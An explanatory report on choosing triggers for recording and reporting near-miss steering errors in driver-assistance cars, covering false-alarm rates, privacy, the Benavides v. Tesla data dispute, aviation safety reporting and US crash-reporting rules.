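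Euclidean TTC presumably divides the straight-line distance between two objects by the rate at which it shrinks. This would work for objects in any direction, but at 100 km/h, a tree 30 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side would have a TTC of about 1.1 seconds even if the car drove straight past it. A predicted version could avoid this by checking whether the paths will meet, but the trigger would then depend on a forecast of the car's own path. During the dive, that forecast might come from the same software that misread the seam. Neither version would register the dive on an empty road unless the car also tracked fixed objects such as trees and posts.

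CLEPA and OICA later made a related argument about lorries and buses, which may help explain their concern. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), they argued that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive a trigger for data that a vehicle stores over several months. They preferred to rely on detected collisions, together with a restraint-system trigger or a new independent one. A vehicle that saves a recording at every hard stop may overwrite the one an investigator needs. This is a good argument if the recorder is meant to preserve evidence of crashes, but it is weaker if the recorder should also capture near misses, because any trigger that captures them will be an unreliable sign of a crash.

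The TTC trigger does not appear to have reached the ADS rules that the UN forum adopted in June 2026. No paper in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* list for 2026 has such a trigger in its title, and in May OICA and CLEPA said the thresholds in the ADS regulations were based on the triggers for event data recorders. A near-miss trigger could return in the second phase of work on the DSSAD, which the Commission proposed in February. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group responsible for the ADS rules has agreed to continue that work, with proposed amendments due by the end of October 2027 and a final milestone a year later.

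Regulators are also drafting a narrower trigger for the EDR. Amendments summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would make it save data when the automatic emergency braking system demands braking. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal by OICA and CLEPA to record TTC for these events, from 0 to 5 seconds in steps of 0.1. TTC would then describe an event that another system had already detected. The steering dive would still go unrecorded unless the car also demanded emergency braking.

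### Surprise

An event is surprising if it differs from what the driving system expected. A common way to measure surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the software had given the event. If the software gave a 50 per cent chance that the car ahead would change lanes, and it did, the surprise is 1 bit. If it gave the lane change only one chance in 1,000, the surprise is about 10 bits. A developer can use this measure without listing every dangerous situation beforehand.

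Whether the dive is surprising depends on which prediction the developer compares it with. The car followed its current plan, but a second earlier the software had predicted that it would stay in the centre of the lane. If the errors in such forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres (an invented figure), a car that ends up 1.3 metres to the right is more than six standard deviations from the forecast. The driver's force on the wheel would also have a high surprise value if the software had given it a low probability.

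Surprise is a poor measure of danger, though. A plastic bag blowing across the road may be hard to predict but harmless. A model trained on a fleet's own recordings can also learn to predict an error that the fleet makes every day, so the error no longer counts as surprising. The probabilities must also be realistic, because if the software assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to something that happens 1 time in 20, the car will report many ordinary events.

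Developers may still want these events for training, because they show where the model predicts badly.

### Events that contradict a safety claim

When choosing events, a developer can also start from its own argument that the system is safe. UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles, calls this a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), UL 4600 requires developers to use safety performance indicators (SPIs) to check whether the protections they planned during design work in practice.

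*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Aaron Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured value with a threshold, tied to a specific claim in the safety case. The value supports the claim while it stays within the threshold, but if it goes beyond, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument or the system.

Not every measurement is a safety performance indicator (SPI). If one camera fails to detect 1 per cent of the objects it should, whether that is acceptable depends on what the other sensors detect. The figure becomes an SPI only when the developer sets a threshold that takes the whole vehicle into account. Koopman and Kane give the example of smooth cornering, which passengers care about but which may have little to do with crashes. They would call it a key performance indicator unless the safety case relied on it.

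Although UL 4600 is about autonomous vehicles, the same method can work for driver assistance. The safety case for the car in the running example might include these invented claims:

- The lane detector does not mistake road repairs for lane markings.
- The system makes no more than one steering dive per 10 million miles.
- Drivers correct unwanted steering before the car leaves the road.

The dive disproves the claim about the lane detector, because one counterexample is enough. It counts towards the limit on dives but does not show whether the fleet has exceeded that limit. It also supports the claim about drivers, because this driver corrected the steering in time.

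To check a claim about how often incidents happen, the developer has to combine reports from the whole fleet. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. If the true rate is at that limit, a fleet that has driven 10 million kilometres has a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one incident (1 − e^−0.1), so a single incident is only weak evidence against the claim. The chance of two or more is about 0.5 per cent. One car's data cannot show whether its incident was the one the safety case allowed for or part of a trend, so the car may need to report an event that would not be alarming on its own.

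In EA22-002, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible before 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact. In a set of 135 incidents, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. These figures refute any claim that drivers always supervise well, but they do not show how often drivers do, because a driver who reacts in time usually avoids the crash.

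The new UN rules make such claims more important to authorities. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the group drafting the rules explained that they rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

The method depends on what the developer chooses to claim. Engineers can't measure "the system steers safely", and if they set a threshold loosely enough, the car will never exceed it. If nobody had thought about road repairs, the dive could contradict only a broader claim about lane keeping. Koopman and Kane regard safety performance indicators as protection against such omissions, because a violation gives the developer a reason to look for what the argument left out. But an event can cause a violation only if some indicator covers it.

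Still, this criterion gives the best reason to report the dive. The misread seam contradicts the claim about the lane detector however common the error is, and whether the road has a ditch or a hard shoulder beside it. But a car usually cannot judge whether a claim is false, so the developer needs a simpler trigger that selects likely cases.

### False alarms in a fleet of a million cars

Any simple trigger will also fire on harmless events. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million cars each drive 30 miles a day with driver assistance on, or 30 million miles in total, and make one steering dive per million miles. A trigger for sharp steering catches 90 per cent of the dives but also fires falsely once per 1,000 miles.

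The developer then also requires that the driver steered against the movement. This keeps 80 per cent of the dives the trigger caught, but only 0.2 per cent of the false reports.

| | Dives per day | False reports per day | Share of reports that are dives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driving | 30 | – | – |
| Sharp steering | 27 | 30,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Sharp steering and driver correction | About 22 | 60 | About 1 in 4 |

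One false report per 1,000 miles is about one a month for each car. If engineers spent two minutes on each clip, they would need 1,000 hours to review one day's reports from the whole fleet, but less than three hours with the second condition.

The drawback is that about eight of the 30 daily dives never reach the developer. Three do not set off the steering trigger, most likely because the movement is too gentle, as it was in Mountain View. The other five or so involve steering sharp enough to set it off, but the car detects no correction. The driver may have braked instead, or the car may have found the real lane again before the driver reacted. Some of these drivers were probably not paying attention. A crash trigger might still save the event if the car hit something hard enough, but the developer might never find out about a car that ran onto a wide verge and stopped.

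The second condition therefore excludes the dives in which supervision may have failed. It also makes the claim about drivers impossible to test, because every remaining report includes a correction. The data would seem to show that drivers always respond, regardless of what happened in the unreported dives.

A driver's steering input is not always a successful correction, either. Among the EA22-002 crashes it analysed in detail, NHTSA identified 55 in which the driver appeared to have accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering while its cruise control stayed on. Of these, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. A snapshot that ended at the override could look like a routine takeover, so the recording has to continue for several seconds afterwards.

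The developer could miss fewer dives by sending less data about each event. Each car could send a short message whenever the steering trigger fired and keep the video for a few days. At 500 bytes per message, the 30,000 daily events would total 15 megabytes a day for the whole fleet. Engineers could then request video from cars whose messages formed a pattern, even if the drivers had not corrected the steering.

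Several reports from the same place would be one such pattern. If 60 false reports a day fell at random on a million stretches of road with equal traffic, the chance that any two would share a stretch on a given day would be about 0.2 per cent (60 × 59 ÷ 2 ÷ 1,000,000). Two reports from the same repaired seam would therefore deserve attention. But real traffic is concentrated on busy roads, which makes coincidences more likely, and one pothole can make many drivers swerve, so someone would still have to watch the video.

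### Random samples of ordinary driving

Triggered reports cannot show how many events the triggers missed. A real developer with only those reports could not calculate the 90 per cent figure in the illustration, because the reports would not include the missed dives.

One solution is to review a random sample of the events that the second condition rejected. In the illustration, it rejects about 29,900 events a day, including about five dives. If the cars sent 1 per cent of the rejected events anyway, engineers would receive about 300 more clips a day and find a rejected dive roughly every 18 days. After a year they would have found about 20, which would suggest that the condition was rejecting about 2,000 dives a year. Chance alone could make that estimate wrong by more than 40 per cent in either direction, but it would still show that the condition was rejecting a substantial number of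 dives.

This sample would still contain none of the three dives a day that never set off the steering trigger. To look for those, the developer would need clips chosen at random. If the fleet sent 10,000 random ten-second clips a day, recorded at an average of 30 mph, they would cover about 833 miles a day and include a steering dive roughly once every 1,200 days.

Random clips are therefore a poor way to find dives, but they can reveal the smaller errors that sometimes lead to them. If the lane detector briefly mistook a seam for a lane line in one clip per 1,000, usually without changing the car's path, the daily sample would contain about ten examples. Triggers based on sharp steering or the driver's reaction would save none of these. Engineers could use the examples to correct the detector before an error lasted long enough to turn the wheel.

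A sample with no errors does not rule out rare ones. If engineers find no errors in n independent random clips, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 clips, that limit is three per 10,000, or about one error every 280 miles of driving. This would be useful evidence about a common perception error, but almost no evidence about an event that happens once per million miles.

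The developer can make a sample more informative by taking extra clips from rain, night driving or a new software version, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. If rain makes up 2 per cent of driving but 10 per cent of the clips, each rain clip should count for a fifth as much as it would in a proportional sample. This weighting cannot make up for missing data from cars that send nothing. If the worst-repaired roads are in areas with poor mobile coverage, even a random sample of the uploaded clips will underestimate how often the software misreads a seam.

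## Whether reporting to the developer should be automatic

After a car detects a steering dive and saves a snapshot, someone has to decide whether to send the snapshot and to whom. Engineers need it to correct the software, but it also shows where the driver was and who was on the road, and it may become evidence in a lawsuit.

### Four designs

| Design | After the steering dive | Main weakness |
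|---|---|---|
| Record only | The snapshot stays in the car until someone retrieves it or newer data overwrite it | The developer usually learns nothing |
| Ask each time | The screen asks the driver for permission to send this snapshot | Many drivers will ignore the question |
| Send automatically | The car sends the snapshot to the developer unless the owner has switched reporting off | The developer alone controls what happens to it |
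| Send to two recipients | The car also sends a copy to an independent body | Two organisations have to keep the data secure |

Event data recorders follow the record-only design. This design protects privacy well and may be enough for a crash that the police will investigate anyway, but nobody retrieves the data from a car that drifted out of its lane and returned safely.

Asking the driver before sending each report gives the driver the most control, and the prompt could include space for a comment on what happened. This works worst after the most serious events, because an injured driver may be unable to answer and one who fears blame has a reason to refuse. A robotaxi has no driver to ask, and the company that developed its software often runs the car too, so the privacy concern is for passengers and people in the street.

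Automatic reporting can still involve consent. An owner might agree once, when setting up the car, and change the setting later. Nobody would then have to send a report in the minutes after the car behaves abnormally.

### The argument for automatic sending

The argument for automatic reporting is that drivers report few dangerous events and often misjudge the cause, that the events are too rare for one owner to notice a pattern, and that only the developer can correct the software in every car. If these claims are true, cars should send the developer the evidence, which is otherwise scattered across thousands of vehicles.

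The Mountain View driver may be an example of under-reporting, since he told his friend and family about the steering but Tesla's service record does not mention it. A recall in 2021 is evidence against under-reporting.

### Recall 21V-846

Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a software update to drivers who were testing an early version of FSD. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), 11,728 cars ran the new version. It contained an error that disrupted communication between two chips when a car woke from a standby mode in which one of them had been asleep. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently and could calculate negative speeds for other vehicles. Some cars responded with false collision warnings or emergency braking.

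Customers began to report this on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, Tesla switched off collision warnings and emergency braking, restored older software, or did both. By evening its engineers could reproduce the error, had found the cause and had written a correction. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. On Tuesday Tesla decided to issue a recall, and by 12 November every affected car had the correction or a later version. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

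According to the chronology, customers raised the alarm. Tesla counted 39 reports over the Sunday and Monday that were or might be related, about one for every 300 cars. The chronology does not mention telemetry as a source of the warning, though engineers may have used vehicle data to find the cause.

These were unusually favourable conditions for human reports. The drivers had signed up to test new software and had received an update the night before, so they knew what to suspect. The car also sounded a chime and displayed a message when it braked. A driver whose car twitches towards the verge months after the last update gets none of these clues.

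Telemetry could probably have alerted Tesla as well. The software had labelled each false activation as an emergency, so Tesla only needed to count activations by software version. Suppose that 5,000 of the cars had driven ten miles each by Sunday lunchtime, and that emergency braking normally activates once every 50,000 miles. One activation would then be normal, but 20 would be far too many to be chance. The same count would miss steering dives, because the software does not label them.

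The recall therefore weakens the claim about drivers but does not refute it. People report well when an error is loud, sudden and affects many cars. They are least likely to report quick corrections that leave no damage, so developers most need another source for those events.

### Rarity and the power to correct

At one dive per million miles, a driver who covers 30 miles a day with driver assistance on would experience one about every 91 years, too rarely to recognise a pattern.

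Errors caused by a particular place recur there. A commuter whose car misreads a seam in the road may see it make the same mistake ten times in a month, as the Mountain View driver apparently did. This owner can recognise the pattern, and might even describe it better than the data do, but cannot tell whether other cars react to similar seams elsewhere.

Detecting rare events also does not require every car to report. If the fleet makes 30 dives a day, a developer that hears from a tenth of its cars still receives about three reports a day before any other losses. The share of cars reporting matters more for errors at a single place. Suppose three different cars dive at one seam in the course of a year. The chance that the developer receives at least two of the three reports is about 3 per cent if 10 per cent of owners share data, and about 97 per cent if 90 per cent do. Since people tend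 to leave settings as they find them, the default setting for sharing could determine whether engineers ever connect the three events.

The claim that only the developer can correct the fleet is mostly true of the software. In 2021, Tesla was sending cars a correction within two days, which no garage or regulator could have done. But the faulty version had reached the cars by the same route, so a developer that can update a whole fleet overnight can also spread an error that quickly. Other people can reduce the danger while the software stays the same. A road authority can resurface the seam, which helps cars of every make, and a regulator can press for a recall if the developer does nothing.

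Having the data also doesn't guarantee that a developer will act quickly. Tesla moved fast in 2021, but it took seven months after a fatal crash to start updating its visibility detector. The argument also has to assume that the developer will examine the reports and act on them, which no car design can ensure. It supports sending a short record of each suspicious event, but gives no reason to send a continuous stream of data or to make the developer the only recipient.

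### Privacy

A car's cameras film pedestrians, other drivers and people in their front gardens, none of whom agreed to this when the owner bought the car. They will rarely find out that they were recorded. Once a clip reaches the developer, their privacy depends on how the developer's staff handle it.

In April 2023 Reuters reported that, according to nine former employees, Tesla workers had shared sensitive images from customers' cars among themselves between 2019 and 2022. According to Fortune's summary of the report (2023), one video apparently showed a naked man approaching a car, and a former employee said that staff could see inside people's garages. The National's reprint of the Reuters text, *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars* (2023), adds that the workers used an internal messaging system and that some clips showed crashes and road rage. US senators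 Markey and Blumenthal asked Tesla why its safeguards had not prevented the sharing and whether executives had known about it. Nine interviews cannot show how common the practice was, but they show that a privacy policy was not enough to stop it.

Better filtering in the car would have kept some of this material from being sent. A car parked in a garage cannot make a steering dive, so a reporting system limited to such events need not save anything there. Software can also blur faces and number plates and leave out cabin footage before sending a clip. Engineers studying the misread seam need to see the road surface, lane markings and any obstacles, which blurring would rarely hide. Crash videos are harder to make harmless, because the distressing part is often what engineers need to examine.

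A selective trigger also protects privacy. In the earlier example of a million cars, requiring a driver's correction as well as sharp steering cut the reports to about 82 a day, so an average car would send one clip every 33 years instead of about one a month. Collecting 10,000 random clips of ordinary driving a day would take one from each car about every 100 days. A developer could reasonably send dive reports automatically but ask owners to volunteer for random sampling, though volunteers may drive on different roads from everyone else.

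Drivers also have reason to worry about how others will interpret the data. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that GM had used a misleading enrolment process for its OnStar Smart Driver feature and had sold precise locations and driving behaviour to third parties without consent. The driving behaviour covered by the resulting order includes hard braking and hard acceleration. A driver who brakes hard because the car has steered towards the verge would generate a hard-braking record. Without the steering data, an insurer could mistake this for careless driving and might charge the driver more, even if the braking prevented a crash.

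The FTC's settlement with GM, made final in January 2026, is one model of a remedy. For five years GM may not disclose location or driver behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, the companies that compile files on individuals for insurers and lenders. For 20 years it must obtain express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from connected vehicles, with some exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. Owners can request a copy of their data and ask GM to delete it. They can also opt out of the collection of location and behaviour data, with limited exceptions. The FTC's summary describes consent before collection, which is compatible with asking once at set-up but does not support a system that the owner never agreed to.

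Data can also leak without anyone selling or sharing them. In December 2024 *Der Spiegel* reported that a mistake in setting up cloud storage at Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, had left data from about 800,000 electric cars exposed on the internet. For about 460,000 of them, the data included precise locations, which could show where an owner lived, worked or spent the night.

A company cannot leak data it has deleted or never collected. To connect three dives at one seam, engineers need to know where each one happened, perhaps to within a few metres, but not where the journey started and ended or who owns the car. A developer could keep the location of the dive and, after 90 days or so, delete the code that links it to a particular car. However, someone injured at that seam a year later might then be unable to obtain the full record of an earlier warning. Any retention period is therefore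 a compromise between privacy and preserving evidence.

### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Collecting reports of near misses may expose a developer to legal risk. If the developer learns of a safety defect, it may have a legal duty to notify the authorities by a deadline. In a later lawsuit, an injured person can use the reports to argue that the company knew about the danger and carried on.

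*Benavides v. Tesla*, a case in federal court in Miami, gives some support to this objection. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he drove through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) while bending to look for a phone he had dropped. He said he was using Autopilot. The car hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent liable and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate.

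In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) objected to how the plaintiffs had argued for that punishment. They had told the court that Tesla was "on notice of dozens of other similar accidents", which Tesla had reported to NHTSA in 2018 and 2019. The judge instructed the jurors to treat those accidents only as evidence of what Tesla knew, and not to infer that a defect had caused them. Tesla argued that the evidence had probably driven the award anyway.

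Punitive damages can depend heavily on what a company knew. According to Tesla's motion, Florida law requires a plaintiff seeking them to prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and intentional misconduct requires actual knowledge that the conduct was wrong and that injury was highly probable. In 2025, a Florida appeal court ruled out punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, because the plaintiff could not show that Tesla "knew or should have known" its driver assistance was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. A cautious lawyer who read both cases might well advise engineers not to collect data on more near misses than they had to.

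The best answer to that lawyer is that deliberate ignorance is a risky defence, because a court can hold a company responsible for a danger it "should have known" about, meaning one that a reasonable company would have discovered. Data can also help a defendant. Tesla's lawyer in Miami called the car's record of the crash "an amazingly helpful piece of information" because, in his view, it showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

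This answer removes only part of the incentive. A plaintiff will find it much harder to prove what a company should have known if the company has no records, and a steering dive that harmed nobody is unlikely to leave records anywhere else. A rule requiring every developer to collect the same kinds of event would reduce the incentive further, since no company could then gain an advantage by collecting less. The Miami case shows why a company might narrow a trigger for legal reasons, but not that Tesla or any other company has done so.

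### What the car sent after the Key Largo crash

The parties in *Benavides* also fought for years over a snapshot, the single file of crash data that Tesla's cars normally compile and send to the company. Tesla's engineers can turn this file into a video that shows what the system detected and planned. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports from court documents that the car in this case uploaded its snapshot immediately after the crash. Tesla's servers returned an automatic confirmation, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

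The plaintiffs began asking for the data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla found a diagnostic log and video from the forward camera, but no snapshot. Its system normally indexes each snapshot by the identity of the car's Autopilot computer and by the journey. When searches under both found nothing, Tesla concluded that the car had never sent the file.

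The Florida Highway Patrol had meanwhile held the car's computers. About two months after the crash, the officer in charge had taken them to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching the computer on could have started automatic processes, such as a software update, that put the deleted file at risk.

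In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computers and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. He searched a copy of the computer's memory and within minutes found the file, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that it had had the snapshot from the beginning.

The recovered data showed the car detecting a parked vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) ahead, roughly 1.9 seconds away at 62 mph, and a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 metres) ahead, roughly 1.3 seconds away. The car's planned path ran straight through the vehicle. The plaintiffs also said that log data showed the radar detecting the vehicle from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact. Both sides could use the data, Tesla to stress how much time an attentive driver would have had, and the plaintiffs to stress that the system had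 not warned McGee that the road was ending.

The two sides still disagree about why the file was missing for so long. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding it and trying to destroy it, while Tesla's lawyer described the company as "clumsy". An engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database, which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's statement that the data were on its servers all along. Someone may have removed one copy, or its index entry, while the files survived elsewhere. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had wilfully withheld data or tried to destroy them, but she called its failure to find them negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs.

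It is also unclear how far the dispute influenced the jury. A Marquette Law School commentary on the verdict mentions the suggestions of deleted data when it discusses the punitive award. Tesla argued that jurors should not have heard these suggestions, and noted that the judge had excluded the handling of data after the crash as a ground for punitive damages. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has taken the case to a federal appeals court. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the company blames the driver's recklessness. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' reply that the jury heard enough evidence of defects and of misleading claims about Autopilot.

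Even on the judge's more charitable reading, the case shows a weakness in sending data automatically to the developer alone. The car detected the crash, saved the data and sent them successfully, but the plaintiffs still had to hire a hacker to prove it. Future plaintiffs may not be able to do the same. Greentheonly told *The Washington Post* that Tesla has tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

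### An independent recipient

An independent body could prevent this kind of dispute without holding every video. When a car sends a snapshot, it could also send the body a hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. Anyone who later has the file could compute the hash again, and even a small change to the file would produce a different result. Stored with the time and a code for the car, the hash would prove that the snapshot existed and show whether the version produced in court was the same one. In the Key Largo case, such a record would have contradicted the conclusion that the car never sent the file, years before anyone opened the computer.

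A hash cannot restore a file that the developer has lost, so for crashes the body could hold an encrypted copy that it opens only for investigators or under a court order. For dives without a crash, the hash and a few lines of data would probably be enough. If the body received those from every developer, it could also notice that cars of several makes were swerving at the same seam and tell the road authority.

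Which body receives the reports affects what developers will be willing to send. A regulator that can fine developers has the expertise to use the data but gives them a reason to send as little as possible. Crash investigators such as the NTSB can't fine them, but they are set up to study individual accidents rather than millions of routine messages. A non-profit custodian with a narrow legal mandate might suit the work better, though someone would have to pay for it, and it would become another target for data thieves.

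### When silence looks like safety

If a fleet sends no dive reports for a month, the software may have driven well, or an update may have disabled the trigger. Managers who watch a chart of reported events can't tell the two apart, and an automatic system is more misleading than a record-only one because people expect it to report problems. Drivers may also stop complaining if they assume the car has already reported the problem. If a developer had relied on its triggers in October 2021 and they had failed, it would have needed those 39 complaints to learn of the problem.

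Part of the remedy is for each car to regularly report the miles it has driven with the reporting software running, even when nothing has happened, so that the developer can tell a lack of anomalies from a failure to report them. If a million cars normally account for 30 million miles a day and the total drops to 20 million, the developer knows that a third of the usual driving is missing from its data. Engineers can also replay recorded drives to the trigger software after each update to check that it still responds.

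Neither measure reveals errors that the trigger wasn't designed to detect. Random clips help find those errors, and so do complaints, which is a reason to keep a report button even in a car that reports automatically. A developer that publishes its number of reported dives should also publish how many miles the reporting software covered and its estimate of the share of dives the software misses.

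### Cost and security

Storage cost is a weak objection to automatic reporting if the trigger is selective. At an assumed 50 megabytes per snapshot, a fleet of a million cars sending 82 a day in total would produce about 1.5 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Staff time costs more, mainly because of false alarms. A small developer has fewer cars and so receives fewer reports, but it also has fewer engineers to share the work and still has to build the whole system.

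Security deserves more attention, because any connection to a car gives attackers something to attack, and a collection of crash videos and locations is worth stealing. Cars that receive updates over the air already have a wireless link, so reporting adds less risk to them than to cars without one. Engineers can limit that risk by letting the reporting software read data from the driving system but not send it commands. An attacker who took over the reporting software could then steal or fake snapshots, but should not be able to steer the car.

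### What aviation protects

Airlines and their regulators have faced the same conflict between learning from errors and punishing them. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

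The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over receiving the reports. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened, and NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database.

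The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except for those about accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it will generally waive the penalty as long as the person reported the event to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. This gives people a reason to report, but a reckless pilot cannot avoid a penalty by filing a report.

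Airlines also analyse flight data routinely, whether or not anyone has complained. In flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) programmes, software searches the recordings of ordinary flights for events such as an unusually steep approach. Usually only a designated gatekeeper, often from the pilots' union, can link an event to a crew and ask them about it. Federal rules bar the FAA from using data from an approved programme for enforcement against the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, pools data from many airlines so that analysts can find hazards that no single airline would recognise.

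The two kinds of programme complement each other. Flight data can show that an aircraft descended too steeply, and a pilot can explain that the chart was confusing. A snapshot of the steering dive with ten seconds of the driver's speech attached would give the developer both kinds of information. NASA warns users of the database against calculating rates from voluntary reports, since nobody knows how many events went unreported. Rates calculated from drivers' complaints would be unreliable for the same reason.

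Several of aviation's protections would suit drivers. If insurers and the police could not use near-miss snapshots against the driver, owners would have less reason to switch reporting off. A gatekeeper at the independent body could keep the record of which car each snapshot came from, so that engineers could put questions to the driver without learning the driver's identity.

Protecting the developer is harder to justify. An airline that finds a fault in its flight data usually did not build the aircraft, and it has good reason to press the manufacturer for a correction. The company that receives a report of a steering dive wrote the software that caused it, holds the data, and is the likely defendant if the next driver reacts too slowly to prevent a crash. If lawmakers gave that company the protection a pilot gets for an honest mistake, they would shield it from evidence about its own product,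 to the detriment of people such as the Benavides family.

A narrower protection could still weaken developers' incentive not to know about near misses. The law could bar punitive damages based solely on a near-miss report if the developer promptly sent the report to the independent body and investigated it within a reasonable time. A person injured in a later crash could still claim compensation and obtain the snapshot. A developer that received ten reports of cars diving at repaired seams and left them unread would lose the protection.

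## What developers must report to authorities

Most reporting rules apply only after a collision, so a developer that has a recording of a sudden swerve usually has no duty to show it to an authority if the driver corrected the car in time. The rules differ in how serious the collision must be, how soon the report is due, and whether they cover driver assistance. In the United States, a separate duty to report safety defects applies with or without a collision.

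### The US Standing General Order

In 2021, NHTSA first ordered companies to report crashes involving automated systems. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It binds only the companies on its service list, so drivers have no duties under it. The list had 106 companies in May 2026, including carmakers, suppliers, developers of driverless vehicles and comma.ai, which develops openpilot.

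For reporting purposes, a crash is a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car with an automated system is involved even if it hits nothing itself, as long as its steering, braking or acceleration contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's impact. A sudden swerve that ends back in the lane without an impact is not a crash, even if the car came within a few centimetres of a ditch.

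The system must also have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch it on counts too. A crash can therefore qualify even if the driver's correction ended automated control before the car hit something.

What the company has to file depends on the outcome and on the type of system.

| Outcome of the crash | Driver assistance | ADS |
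|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital for treatment, airbag deployment, or a vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| None of these, but a vehicle needs towing | No report | Within five days |
| Only property damage, probably more than $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less, and the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
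| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle | No report | No report |

A vulnerable road user is anyone not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The five-day criteria apply to everyone in the crash. If the dive makes another driver swerve into a barrier and that driver's airbag deploys, the maker of the diving car may have to file a report even if its own car is undamaged.

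The $1,000 threshold mainly removes cases in which someone bumps into a stationary robotaxi. Reporting rules for robotaxis and cars with driver assistance still differ greatly. A robotaxi that scuffs a wheel against the kerb while driving would require a monthly report, even if the damage came to perhaps $200. A car with driver assistance could do $8,000 of damage to itself and a guard rail without any report, as long as nobody went to hospital and no airbag deployed. NHTSA's reason is that an ADS performs the whole driving task without a driver. That justifies closer scrutiny of robotaxis, but the difference in rules also means that the agency receives little information about minor crashes in the much larger fleet of privately owned cars.

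### Notice from any source

A company's deadline runs from the day it receives notice of a crash. NHTSA defines notice as information from any internal or external source and in any form, including media reports, customer complaints and lawsuits, even if the company has not verified it. The main exception is a crash the company knows about only from another company's report under the order. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a document about renewing the order, stresses that the definition is not limited to telemetry.

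A maker therefore cannot ignore a crash it read about in a newspaper just because the car sent no data. But the order does not require it to look for crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the published data, notes that makers of privately owned cars may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them. Even then, the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. After filing a five-day report, a company must update the report if it receives important new information, but it has no duty to gather more.

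These gaps make it unwise to rank companies by their number of reports. Suppose two makers each have 100 reportable crashes a year. One learns of 90 through telemetry, and the other learns of 20 through customers. The maker with better data would appear to have 4.5 times as many crashes. Companies also do not have to report the size of their fleets or the distance driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

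Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, called the reliance on notice "a significant weakness" and gave the example of Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance system. The NTSB found that Ford ran telemetry programmes to evaluate the system but had not designed them to send crash data. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post. It learned of another in Philadelphia a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it.

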